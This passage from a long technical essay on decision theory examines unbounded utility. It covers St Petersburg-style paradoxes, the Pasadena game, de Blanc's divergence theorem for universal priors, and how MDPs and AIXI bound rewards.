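The tickets are equally good, so she sets out to trade. At the door she learns that the coin for ticket B first landed heads on toss 4, which makes it worth $16. Her own ticket is still worth more to her than any finite amount, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever ticket B was worth, so she was certain to do worse than if she had stayed home.

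Lin could avoid this by predicting what she will do, but in another version her foresight costs her money. The other owner will visit her, tell her what ticket A pays, and offer to swap tickets if she adds $100. She can pay $50 beforehand to cancel the visit. She knows she would accept the swap whatever finite amount ticket A paid, leaving her with ticket B minus $100. That is worse than ticket A minus $50, so she pays to avoid learning what ticket A pays. But she could have allowed the visit, refused the swap and kept ticket A without paying anything.

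Lin violates what Russell and Isaacs call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. The principle applies when the possibilities are divided into a finite or countably infinite number of events, each with positive probability. If one option is at least as good as another given each event, it must be at least as good overall, and if it is also better given at least one event, it must be better overall. Lin prefers ticket B given any particular result for ticket A, and she prefers ticket A given any particular result for ticket B. By the principle, each ticket would have to be better than the other.

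Countable Independence is the corresponding principle for mixtures. If we replace a gamble in a countable mixture with a better one, and make none of the others worse, the mixture must improve. The St Petersburg gamble is a countable mixture of its own prizes. If we replace every prize with a copy of the whole gamble and keep the probabilities the same, the result is still the St Petersburg gamble. But each copy is better than the prize it replaces, so Countable Independence implies that the gamble is better than itself.

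Russell and Isaacs defend these principles with the arguments theorists already use for finitely many events. People who violate the finite version can also end up with a plan that is certain to do worse than another, pay to avoid information, or reject advice from a better-informed friend with the same goals. Eve's case doesn't answer these arguments, because any set of pieces she could choose is worse than some other set, while Lin has only three plans and none is certain to do better than staying home. Saying that each of Lin's choices is rational when she makes it, and that she can't control her later self, would also excuse people who violate the finite version.

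Another response is to limit the principles to gambles that aren't better than all their own outcomes. Someone who learned decision theory from finite cases might well expect some of its rules to need this kind of adjustment. Christiano objects that if payoffs are unbounded in both directions, the agent has to give up more. Some mixture of gambles won't even be at least as good as a particular outcome, although every gamble in the mixture is better than that outcome. He doesn't think a theory that allows this should be called expected utility maximization.

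Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to conclude from their argument. They quote McGee's objection that an agent with bounded utility would have to give up a thousand years of happiness for a Snickers bar today, if those years began far enough in the future. They also discuss Methuselah, who prefers any nonzero chance of extra life to a dollar if it would give him enough years. His preferences seem fine to them but lead to the same trouble as Lin's.

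### What if Lin can't learn the result?

Lin's losses depend on her finding out exactly what a ticket pays. No fixed amount of memory is enough for this, because the game can take any number of tosses. Suppose she can record any result up to toss 1,023, but after that she can record only that the first heads came later. In the first story, she still keeps ticket A if the coin for ticket B landed heads by toss 1,023. If the first heads came later, ticket B is as good as an ordinary ticket with every prize multiplied by 2^1023, so she trades. The trip now almost certainly costs her $50, but it gives her a tiny chance of a far better ticket. The loss is no longer certain, because she divides the possibilities into only finitely many events.

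A defender of the argument can reply that each result takes only finite memory, and that we can imagine Lin's memory growing whenever she needs more. Such growth may be physically impossible, since enough memory in one place would collapse into a black hole. But anyone who takes the St Petersburg gamble seriously already considers extremely remote possibilities.

Lin doesn't have to be certain she will learn the result. Suppose that if heads first comes on toss k, she finds this out with probability r_k. The cases in which she finds out contribute r_k × 2^-k × 2^k = r_k to the ticket's expected value. If r_k is always one in a million, the sum of these contributions is infinite, and a modified version of the argument still works. If r_k halves with each toss, the sum is finite. The memory objection therefore succeeds only if Lin thinks she is much less likely to learn the results that would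 pay the most.

The objection doesn't affect Christiano's theorems, because the agent only has to compare gambles, and nobody has to learn how a gamble turned out. A finite description of each gamble he uses is enough to make the comparison.

### The Pasadena game

In 2004 Harris Nover and Alan Hájek described a gamble whose expected value depends on the order in which we add up its possible outcomes. In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss k, the player wins 2^k/k units of utility when k is odd and loses that amount when k is even. The first few payoffs are 2, −2, 2.67, −4 and 6.4. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives

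1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − …

If we add these terms in the order of the tosses, the running total approaches the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. Adding them in a different order can change the total, even though we still include every term exactly once.

| Order, repeated forever | Total |
|---|---|
| two gains, then one loss | 1.040 |
| one gain, then one loss | 0.693 |
| one gain, then two losses | 0.347 |
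| one gain, then four losses | 0 |
| one gain, then nine losses | −0.405 |

The gains alone, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + …, add up to infinity, and so do the losses. There are always enough gains left to push the total up and enough losses left to push it down, so we can reach any number by choosing a suitable order. The coin tosses give the prizes an order, but the player could receive exactly the same gamble from a machine that picks one of the prizes at random with the right probabilities, and then the prizes would have no natural order.

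### Relative expectations and infinite numbers

Suppose someone adds 1 to every payoff in the Pasadena game. The new game is clearly better, although neither game has an expected value. Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory explains this by comparing two acts within each state before adding anything up:

R(A, B) = P(s₁) · [U(A, s₁) − U(B, s₁)] + P(s₂) · [U(A, s₂) − U(B, s₂)] + …

If R(A, B) is positive, A is better than B. The improved Pasadena game pays 1 more than the original in every state, so its expectation relative to the original is 1. But if we compare the original game with getting nothing, the differences are the game's own payoffs, and their total again depends on the order in which we add them. The theory also can't compare Lin's two tickets, because each has infinite expected advantages over the other, and these would have to cancel out.

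Replacing ordinary numbers with hyperreals doesn't prevent Christiano's contradictions, because his assumptions are about preferences, not numbers. A commenter who favors hyperreal utilities agrees, and recommends them for comparing infinitely valuable universes but not necessarily for comparing gambles over those universes.

Russell and Isaacs also cite a result by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane about unbounded utility and gambles with the same probabilities. To see the difficulty, let S be the payoff of a St Petersburg gamble, and toss one extra coin. Gamble H pays 2S if the extra coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails. Gamble T pays 2 on heads and 2S on tails. H and T each pay 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, just like the original gamble. But however the extra coin lands, H and T together pay 2S + 2. If gambles with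 the same probabilities have the same value v, and values add up, then 2v = 2v + 2. This equation holds if v is ∞, but not if v is a hyperreal number.

Infinite values can still represent some preferences consistently. For example, the person who finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park satisfies Countable Independence. We can give the aquarium the value (1, 0), the park (0, 1) and staying home (0, 0). We average each component separately to value a gamble, then compare first components, using the second only to break ties. A 1 percent chance of the aquarium is then worth (0.01, 0), which beats the park's (0, 1).

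Russell and Isaacs show that, for agents with complete and transitive preferences, Countable Independence allows exactly the preferences that we can represent with sequences of this kind whose components are all bounded, including infinitely long sequences. An agent could care about today's happiness first, use tomorrow's only to break ties, and so on forever, but she couldn't treat each later day as infinitely more important than the one before. Countable Independence therefore allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, but it rules out an endless series of outcomes that each double the value of the last.

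### Restricting what the agent can believe

Scott Garrabrant and David "davidad" Dalrymple defend unbounded utility by blaming these problems on utility functions that aren't integrable. If extreme outcomes are unlikely enough, an agent can value them without limit and still have finite expected utilities. She would then not have to rank the gambles in Christiano's proofs. As in Fishburn's 1975 theory, her set of possible beliefs can include every finite mixture of its members, but not every countable one. Garrabrant notes that it can also include whatever she would believe after learning something that had positive probability.

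In an example from a comment on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, every planet is worth 1 to the agent, and the universe contains exactly n planets with probability 2^-n, so the expected utility is 2. A casino in such a universe would be very unlikely to have enough planets to pay out McGee's bets. Another comment compares McGee's argument to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to be +∞ if we pair the terms one way and −∞ if we pair them another. Mathematicians conclude that the series has no sum, not that there must be a largest whole number.

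The simplest way to restrict the agent's beliefs is finite support, where she gives positive probability to only finitely many outcomes at a time. Every expected utility is then a finite sum, but she can't have even ordinary beliefs about how many times she will have to toss a coin to get heads.

A second option is to require every gamble to have compact support and the utility function to be continuous. A compact set of numbers includes its endpoints and doesn't extend forever, like the line from 0 to 100. Any continuous function is bounded on such a set, so the expected utility is finite. The agent can now have beliefs about where a dart will land on a line, and her utility can still be unbounded overall, because different gambles can use longer and longer lines. But she still can't use the normal distribution or have ordinary beliefs about the coin. How much the restriction achieves also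 depends on the outcomes. If they are infinite sequences from a finite alphabet, any continuous utility function is bounded anyway.

A third option is to choose one prior distribution P that gives the agent a finite expected utility (counting losses as positive amounts, so that gains and losses can't cancel). She can then have any beliefs Q for which there is some constant c such that

Q(E) ≤ c · P(E) for every event E

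Her expected utility under Q is at most c times as large. In the example with planets, learning that there are at least 20 can make some possibilities 2^19 times as likely, but raises her expected utility only from 2 to 21. If she learns something that had probability p, her new beliefs satisfy the inequality with c = 1/p, so she can keep updating without leaving the allowed set. The utility x^(-1/2) in the earlier example works for the same reason.

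| Restriction | Beliefs about the number of tosses until heads | Normal distribution | What keeps expected utility finite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite support | Excluded | Excluded | There are finitely many terms to add |
| Compact support, continuous utility | Excluded | Excluded | Utility is bounded on each compact set |
| Beliefs within a constant multiple of a fixed prior | Allowed with a suitable prior | Allowed with a suitable prior | The prior's expected utility is finite |

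The third option seems best for an agent who learns from experience, since it allows infinitely many outcomes and restricts only how likely the extreme ones are. But she has to choose a prior that suits her utility function, and a universal prior generally doesn't assign low enough probabilities to very large payoffs. Christiano thinks his own beliefs have the same problem as the St Petersburg gamble, for example when he considers the expected number of happy people.

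Some defenders suggest a leverage penalty, which assigns a very low probability to any one person's decision affecting an enormous number of people. Christiano replies that this may be a reasonable view about the influence of a single decision, but it doesn't limit the value of a whole universe. If a universe could contain N people affected by one decision, it could also contain N people who each make ordinary decisions about their own lunch. The total at stake is just as large, but nobody in that universe has unusual influence.

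He also objects, much as Kennaway's critic did, that the agent then has no preferences about the excluded gambles, even in a thought experiment. A defender can answer that the agent may imagine a St Petersburg game of any length, as long as she thinks longer games are unlikely enough to be genuine. But this answer covers only finite versions of the game.

### Finite gambles and earlier decisions

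Several commenters on Christiano's theorems prefer finite support because nobody can consider more than finitely many outcomes at once. Christiano replies that he can keep listing ways the universe might be and never run out. One commenter then suggests that Christiano represent his beliefs as a sequence of finite gambles, adding possibilities as he thinks of them. But the expected utilities in this sequence may never converge. For the Pasadena game, two people who consider the same outcomes in different orders could arrive at different values. Christiano asks what would determine the right sequence, and whether any sensible preferences would depend on it. He thinks the best option for someone committed to unbounded utility may be to stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty, though he doesn't have a replacement.

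He also questions what unbounded utility would mean if every gamble were finite. If only finitely many outcomes are possible in total, one of them is best and utility is bounded. If there are infinitely many outcomes but each decision can lead to only finitely many of them, it isn't clear in what sense the remaining outcomes exist for the agent making it. The obvious answer is that she might face any of infinitely many decisions, each with its own finite set of outcomes.

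Christiano objects that someone else may already have made a choice that affects which decision she faces. His example is his parents deciding how to raise him. If he might later face any of infinitely many decisions, their choice could lead to infinitely many outcomes, even though each of his own choices could lead to only finitely many.

Suppose parents think their child will face decision k with probability 2^-k, for k = 1, 2, 3, ..., and that her best option in decision k is worth 2^k for certain. The child never has to evaluate an infinite gamble. But if her parents expect her to choose well, each possible decision adds 1 to the expected utility of raising her, so they face the St Petersburg gamble. They can avoid it only if they give the later decisions lower probabilities, so that the total is finite. The number of options in each of the child's decisions makes no difference.

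## What happens when the hypotheses include every computable environment?

An agent with unbounded utility can keep her expected utilities finite if she thinks very large payoffs are unlikely enough. But she may also want to give some probability to every world that a program can compute, and the standard way of doing this makes large payoffs too likely. Every option she hasn't tried then has an infinite or undefined expected utility. If she considers only programs up to a certain length, her expected utilities are finite, but no computable function bounds their growth as she allows longer programs.

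### The universal prior

Marcus Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* explains Solomonoff's universal prior with a computer that reads coin tosses. Someone tosses a fair coin again and again and feeds the results, as 0s and 1s, to a machine that can run any program. The prior probability of a string b is the chance that the machine's output begins with b. A program of length ℓ comes up with probability 2^-ℓ, so

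M(b) = 2^-ℓ(p₁) + 2^-ℓ(p₂) + …

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the programs that make the machine print b, and ℓ(p₁) is the length of p₁ in bits. (A program ends at the last bit the machine reads before it finishes printing b, so no program counts twice.)

Shorter programs get more weight. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) compares a program that prints zeros forever with one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever. The second program needs a counter. If the counter makes it 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the first program's weight. Neth points out that the second program could be shorter on a different universal machine. But each machine can run the other's programs with a translator of fixed length, so changing machines changes each probability by at most a constant factor. When payoffs are never negative, changing machines therefore can't make an infinite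 expected utility finite.

Hutter presents the prior as a compromise between Occam's razor, which favors simple hypotheses, and Epicurus's principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the evidence. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* notes that the hypotheses, which are computable distributions, include all of today's valid physics theories.

An agent with this prior can also learn any computable pattern. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence she observes. Her prior gives every beginning of that sequence a probability of at least 2^-100. Whenever she gives the actual next bit a probability of one half or less, the probability of the sequence so far falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence continues.

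No computable prior can learn every computable pattern. Neth describes Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument for this. For any computable prior, a program can generate a sequence by choosing, at each step, the bit to which the prior assigns the lower probability. The prior never gives the next bit more than a one-half chance, so it gives the whole sequence probability 0. To give every computable sequence a positive probability, an agent therefore needs an uncomputable prior, which a real machine can only approximate.

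### De Blanc's theorem

De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers a single choice. The environment is an unknown function that takes a whole number as input and returns a whole number. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and wants to know the expected utility of another one, k. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- **Every computable hypothesis that fits the data has positive probability.** The agent may also consider uncomputable hypotheses.
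- **The probabilities have a positive computable lower bound.** Given any program that computes one of these hypotheses, an algorithm can return a positive number no larger than the hypothesis's probability. The probabilities themselves may be uncomputable.
- **The size of the agent's utility, ignoring its sign, is always at least as large as that of some unbounded computable function.** The utility function itself may be uncomputable.

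The expected utility of input k is the sum

EU(k) = Σ P(f) · U(f(k))

over all hypotheses f. De Blanc proves that this sum doesn't converge, because infinitely many of its terms have size 1 or more. If payoffs are never negative, every untried input has infinite expected utility, and the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them. If payoffs can be negative too, the sum may have no value at all.

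A universal prior satisfies the second assumption, because the length of a program gives a lower bound on the probability of the hypothesis it computes. An unbounded computable utility function satisfies the third, because it can serve as its own lower bound. A bounded utility function has finite expected values. So under the first two assumptions, a computable utility function has finite expected values exactly when it is bounded.

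### How the proof works

Number all programs 0, 1, 2 and so on. Let B(n) be the largest output that programs 0 to n give on input k, ignoring programs that never halt on k. De Blanc first shows that B(n) exceeds any computable function f(n) for infinitely many n.

Suppose it didn't. Then adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is always greater than B. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can use its own number in a calculation, so some program, with number m, outputs F(m) on every input. But B(m) is at least as large as the output of program m, which is F(m), so F is not always greater than B, a contradiction.

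De Blanc then turns each program n into an environment E_n, which works as follows:

1. If the agent has already tried an input, return the output she observed.
2. For any other input, run program n on k and wait for its answer.
3. Search for an output whose utility is at least that large in size, using the computable lower bound on utility, and return it.

If program n answers, E_n is a computable function that fits the data, so it has positive probability. An algorithm can write the program for E_n and find a lower bound on its probability. Let q(n) be 1 divided by the smallest of these bounds for E_0 to E_n. For example, if the smallest bound is one in a million, q(n) is a million. (The bound may be 0 if a program never answers, and q ignores these cases.)

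Because q is computable, B(n) is greater than q(n) for infinitely many n. For each such n, some program numbered from 0 to n outputs B(n), and the environment built from it has utility of size at least B(n) and probability at least 1/q(n). Its term in the sum therefore has size at least B(n)/q(n), which exceeds 1. Since B(n) is unbounded, this gives infinitely many different environments.

The function B resembles the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó's S(n) is the largest number of steps that a Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) with n states and two symbols can take before halting when it starts from a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that S(5) is 47,176,870.

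The table describes a hypothetical environment that runs the longest-running n-state machine and gives one unit of utility per step. The environment's weight is 2^-b, where b is the number of bits in a simple description of the machine.

| States | Bits | Steps before halting | Steps × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 0.00009 |
| 3 | 24 | 21 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 40 | 107 | 0.0000000001 |
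| 5 | 50 | 47,176,870 | 0.00000004 |
| 6 | 60 | more than 2↑↑↑5 | more than 2↑↑↑5 / 2^60 |

The number 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of twos whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. Dividing it by 2^60 makes almost no difference. Someone who calculated only the first five rows might easily conclude that large payoffs barely affected the total.

### A St Petersburg game inside the prior

Paul Christiano gives a shorter argument that, for any unbounded computable utility function, a universal prior contains a St Petersburg game. A program can use some of its own bits as coin tosses. Suppose it reads bits until the first 1, at bit k, then finds and delivers an outcome worth at least 2^k. If the instructions take 1,000 bits, the whole program has length 1,000 + k and weight 2^-(1,000+k). Each value of k therefore adds at least 2^-1,000 to the expected utility. This minimum is tiny, but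 it is the same for every k, so the total is infinite.

De Blanc's theorem also covers priors in which weights fall much faster. If program i has weight 2^-i, for instance, each extra bit of program length roughly doubles i and so roughly squares the weight. The program in Christiano's argument can offset this by finding outcomes worth 2^(2^(2k)). Once k is large enough, each further value of k adds more than 1 to the sum.

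So computable payoffs are already enough to make the expected utility infinite. De Blanc's use of B is still valuable because it shows how quickly the total grows as the agent considers longer programs.

### A cap on program length

A real machine might consider only hypotheses with programs of at most L bits. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) such programs, so the sum is finite. Let V(L) be the resulting expected utility of input k, and suppose payoffs are never negative.

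De Blanc doesn't discuss this case, but we can derive what happens by changing one step of his proof. Choose any computable function g, such as one that returns a tower of L twos. For each environment E_n, divide g(length of its program) by the lower bound on its probability, and let q(n) be the largest result for E_0 to E_n. This new q is still computable, so B(n) again exceeds it infinitely often. For infinitely many environments, we then have

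probability × utility ≥ g(length of the program)

If one of these programs has length L, then V(L) is at least g(L), because the other terms can't be negative. There are only finitely many programs of each length, so this bound holds for infinitely many L. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 under the cap would only make V(L) larger.

The expected utility is therefore finite at every cap, but no computable function bounds V(L) from above for every L. The agent can't calculate V(L) up to some cap and then use a general rule to bound what the longer programs could add. Whether her ranking of two inputs ever stabilizes as the cap rises can depend on small details of the programming language. For every program that assigns a huge utility to one input, there is another, at most slightly longer, that assigns the same utility to the other input, and a cap may allow one program and exclude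 the other.

Calculating V(L) is also difficult because the agent has to know which programs return an answer. Blanchard and colleagues had to examine 181,385,789 five-state machines to establish S(5). One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so running it wouldn't have shown that it never halts.

At larger caps, V(L) is still finite, but ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics, may be unable to prove any particular upper limit on it. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a 748-state machine that halts only if ZF contains a contradiction. A simple description of this machine takes about 18,000 bits, or just over two kilobytes. An environment could run the machine and, if it halts, give a payoff of one unit per step. Suppose the cap allows this environment and ZF could prove that V(L) is below some particular number. ZF could then also prove a limit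 on how long the machine could run before halting. By running the machine past that limit, we could prove within ZF that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, this is impossible if ZF is consistent.

### Repeated choices and perceptions

In his 2009 paper, de Blanc extends the result to an agent who exchanges actions and perceptions with her environment forever. She now evaluates policies, which are rules for choosing each action from the history so far. Her utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of perceptions. If, for any number, a program can find a finite series of perceptions that guarantees a utility above that number, then every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. A matching result covers utilities with no lower limit, and if utility has no limit in either direction, the expected utility is always undefined.

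This theorem can apply even if the agent's perceptions come from a finite alphabet, although a fully computable utility function would then have to be bounded. For example, suppose the agent's utility is n if an alarm first sounds at step n, and 0 if it never sounds. This function isn't computable in de Blanc's sense, because a program can't rule out a later alarm. But once the alarm has sounded, the program can compute the utility, so it can find sequences that guarantee as much utility as we like.

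More evidence doesn't solve the problem. The environments in the proof reproduce everything the agent has seen so far and then produce perceptions with very high utility. They predicted the agent's past observations with certainty, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probability.

Her actions don't affect what she perceives in these environments, so she might try to ignore these environments by comparing policies within each environment, as Colyvan's relative expectation theory does. But the proof also works with environments that give her the high-utility perceptions only if her next action is 0, and with others that do so only if it is 1. When she compares a policy that takes action 0 next with one that takes action 1, infinitely many large differences favor each policy, so the sum of the differences is undefined.

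De Blanc thinks his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that a person cares about her perception of her family and friends rather than the people themselves. His theorem doesn't cover other kinds of utility, though he thinks it might generalize to some. Christiano's argument suggests that it often would generalize. If each hypothesis is a program that simulates a universe, and the agent values the number of happy people in it, then some program has, for every k, a 2^-k probability of picking a universe with at least 2^k happy people. The agent's expected utility is then infinite, even if she never perceives most of these people.

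### A proposed counterexample

After the 2007 paper appeared, one reader proposed a counterexample online. The agent's utility equals the number that the environment returns, and her hypotheses are the functions

f_i(k) = (2(1 − 2^-k))^i for i = 1, 2, 3, …

She gives f_i a probability of 3/4^i, and these probabilities add up to 1. Since f_i(k) is always less than 2^i, the expected utility of any input is less than

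3 · 2/4 + 3 · 4/16 + 3 · 8/64 + … = 3

The calculation is correct, but the example doesn't satisfy the theorem's first assumption. Suppose the agent has tried the inputs from 1 to 10 and every result matches f_4. Another computable function gives the same results for those inputs but returns 10^100 for every other input, so the theorem requires her to give it positive probability. However many inputs she tries, there are infinitely many such functions, and her list omits almost all of them. The reader accepted this objection.

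An agent could still consider only the hypotheses on this list, but she would have to be certain that many strange hypotheses are false even though nothing she has seen rules them out. One commenter's example is a world in which the laws of physics hold on every day except one.

### Which assumption could the agent drop?

De Blanc suggests considering a smaller set of hypotheses. By Putnam's argument, any computable prior already gives probability 0 to some computable sequences, so the agent may never learn certain simple patterns. Leaving out some hypotheses isn't enough by itself, because her expected utility is still infinite if even one remaining hypothesis describes a St Petersburg game. She has to choose which hypotheses to exclude based on their payoffs as well as their plausibility.

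Another option is to use a utility function that no program can compute or usefully bound. De Blanc's example is an agent who values a sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. He says her utility is unbounded but every policy has finite expected utility. This is true for computable policies if program i has weight 2^-i, because complexity grows only about as fast as the logarithm of i.

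But it fails for the more usual weights of 2^-K, where K is the complexity of the hypothesis. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proves that the sum of K · 2^-K over all finite strings is infinite. If the sum were finite, dividing each term by the total would give a new probability distribution that a program could approximate from below. A universal distribution must give each string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that any such distribution gives it. But the new distribution is larger than 2^-K by a factor proportional to K, which has no upper limit, so no fixed fraction would work. An environment can spell out any finite string and then repeat one symbol forever, so the agent's expected utility is infinite too. Tadaki's proof works even if we replace the factor K with its logarithm, so slowing the growth of the agent's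 utility from K to log K doesn't help.

The agent could instead keep every computable hypothesis and drop the lower bound on probabilities. Suppose she divides the usual weight of program i by 1 + M_i, where M_i is the size of the largest utility it produces on any of the inputs from 0 to i. For any input k, the terms from program k onward then add up to at most the total of the usual weights. Only finitely many terms come before these, so every input has a finite expected utility. This is consistent with de Blanc's theorem, which requires a computable lower bound on the weights. The new weights have no such bound, because M_i doesn't exist for a program that never returns an output, and no algorithm can identify all such programs in advance. One commenter thought this requirement made the theorem easy to overstate.

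The adjustment has a fairly small effect on learning. If the true hypothesis has a 100-bit program and a payoff of 10^100, its weight falls by a factor of about 2^332, so the limit on the agent's mistakes rises from 100 to about 432. The larger problem is that the agent's beliefs now depend on its values. Two hypotheses can be equally simple and fit the data equally well, yet the agent considers one far less likely because more is at stake if it is true. Someone with different values would reach different conclusions from the same evidence. Defenders of a leverage penalty, by contrast, justify it by how much influence one person is likely to have.

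De Blanc thinks the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function, which lets the agent keep the universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter define a universal agent with bounded utility that can have goals other than maximizing rewards. Its utility function is bounded because it is continuous and the histories come from a finite alphabet. McGee's objection about the Snickers bar applies to an agent with bounded utility, whatever its prior.

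## Which payoff problems do standard agent models exclude by construction?

Most standard agent models already have the bounded utility function that de Blanc suggests, though usually because it makes the mathematics work rather than because anyone argued that value has a limit. The bound can come from limits on reward size combined with discounting, from a continuity condition, or from the range of quantities the agent can estimate. Having a small number of states isn't enough to bound utility.

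### Discounted rewards

In a Markov decision process, an agent chooses an action at each step, receives a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on her present state and action. This is the usual model in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards. The agent's utility is the sum of her rewards, and each step of delay normally multiplies a reward by a discount factor g between 0 and 1. If no reward is larger than r, her utility is at most

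r + gr + g²r + … = r/(1 − g)

| Discount factor g | Highest possible utility when r = 1 | Steps that carry 99 percent of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 |

The bound needs both assumptions. Without discounting, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to infinity. With a discount factor of 0.99, rewards that double at every step also add up to infinity, because each discounted reward is 1.98 times the one before.

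*Unbounded Markov Dynamic Programming with Weighted Supremum Norm Perov Contractions* (Toda, 2023) explains that bounded rewards also make values easy to calculate. Suppose two estimates of the value of every state differ by at most 10. The agent recomputes each estimate by adding the next reward to 0.99 times the estimated value of the next state. The new estimates differ by at most 9.9. Repeating this brings any two estimates together, so each state has exactly one correct value. If rewards are unbounded, the difference between two estimates may grow without limit from state to state, so this argument doesn't apply.

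Discounting also excludes some puzzles with bounded payoffs. With r = 1 and g = 0.99, everything that happens after the first 1,000 steps can change the agent's utility by at most 0.0043. Eve's problem with the apple can't arise under these conditions. God expels her only if she takes infinitely many pieces, but she could still stop after any step, so no reward at a single step can represent the expulsion.

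### A St Petersburg gamble with two states

The limit r/(1 − g) does not depend on the number of states. Without bounded rewards and discounting, even two states can produce an infinite expected utility. Suppose a process starts in the state "playing", and someone tosses a fair coin at each step. Tails leaves it in "playing" and heads moves it to "stopped", where it stays. The process stops on toss k with probability 2^-k.

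| Utility if the process stops on toss k | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| 1 for each toss, discounted by 0.9 per step | 1.82 |
| k | 2 |
| 2 · 1.9^(k−1) | 20 |
| 2^k | infinite |

The states and probabilities are the same in every row. The last row, the St Petersburg gamble, requires only a utility function that depends on the length of the history.

Such a utility function may look contrived, but it satisfies some fairly natural axioms. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, derive reward functions from preferences over sequences of events. Their memorylessness axiom requires that an event either leaves the agent's ranking of possible futures unchanged or makes her indifferent between all of them. If utilities are single numbers, the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

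U(e, then τ) = r(e) + m(e) · U(τ)

where r(e) is the event's reward and m(e) is a multiplier that can't be negative. The multiplier has no upper limit. Let tails have reward 0 and multiplier 2, and let heads have reward 2 and multiplier 0. A sequence that ends with heads on toss k is then worth exactly 2^k. An agent who ranks only gambles with finitely many outcomes can have this utility function and satisfy all the axioms.

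A stronger axiom replaces the separate multipliers with a single discount factor from 0 to 1. Putting the same event in front of two futures then multiplies the difference between their utilities by that factor. The St Petersburg gamble violates this axiom because tails doubles the difference. If the factor is below 1 and there are finitely many kinds of event, utility is bounded. The axiom therefore excludes the gamble by restricting how delay affects value.

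### Rewards with no upper limit

Economists often need unbounded rewards, for example when a saver's satisfaction keeps rising with her consumption. They can allow these by restricting how fast the rewards grow. Toda describes the standard method, which gives each state x a positive weight κ(x). Every reward must be at most some fixed multiple of the weight of the state where the agent receives it. There must also be a number c below 1 such that, for every state and action,

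g · (expected weight of the next state) / κ(x) ≤ c

The value of a state is then at most a fixed multiple of κ(x)/(1 − c). Suppose an agent receives a reward equal to her wealth at each step, her wealth grows by at most 5 percent per step on average, and g is 0.9. If the weight is her wealth, then c is 0.945 and her expected utility is at most about 18 times her current wealth. Her expected utility is therefore finite in every state, although no single upper limit holds for all states.

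Toda replaces this limit on growth in every state with a weaker limit on average growth. Suppose each period is an expansion or a recession with equal probability, and the agent's wealth grows by 20 percent in an expansion and not at all in a recession. With g = 0.9 and wealth as the weight, the standard condition fails during expansions because 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08, which is above 1. But the average of 1.08 and 0.9 is 0.99, so her expected utility is finite. It equals 100 times her wealth before she learns whether the period is an expansion or a recession.

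Toda's theorem also allows the discount factor to depend on the transition, and it can exceed 1 for some transitions. We can use this to see how close the St Petersburg gamble is to having a finite value. If each tails multiplies the value of the future by m, the value V of the state "playing" satisfies

V = 1 + (m/2) · V

For m = 1.9, V is 20, as in the table. For m = 2, the equation becomes V = 1 + V, which no finite number satisfies. This gamble just fails Toda's condition, which requires m/2 to be less than 1.

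Dufour and Genadot (2017) handle unbounded rewards another way. In *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, they prove that optimal strategies exist under general conditions even if rewards have no upper or lower limit.

### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, chooses actions to maximize its expected reward under a universal prior. It treats each complete history as a separate state, so it never visits the same state twice and has infinitely many possible states. It also has the kind of prior that makes expected utility diverge in de Blanc's theorem when utilities are unbounded.

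*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* keeps expected rewards finite by assuming finitely many possible actions and perceptions, rewards between 0 and a fixed maximum, and a finite lifetime. Hutter says he makes these assumptions to "avoid cumbersome convergence and existence considerations". He has in mind a lifetime of around 2^32 steps, so if the maximum reward per step is 1, the total cannot exceed about 4.3 billion.

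*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) replaces the finite lifetime with discount weights that have a finite sum. The weights don't have to shrink by the same factor each time. For example, the weights 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on add up to about 1.64. An agent with these weights looks further ahead as it gets older. At step 100, it has to look about 9,900 steps ahead to cover 99 percent of the remaining weight, while an agent with a constant discount factor of 0.99 always has to look 459 steps ahead. The finite-sum requirement excludes the weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which would give a constant reward of 1 infinite value.

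Leike also assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1. He says this isn't very restrictive, since multiplying every reward by a positive number or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the best policy. That justifies choosing 0 and 1 as the bounds, but not assuming that bounds exist, because rescaling and shifting can't make unbounded rewards bounded. He requires bounds because without them, discounted sums of rewards might diverge and the best actions might no longer be clear.

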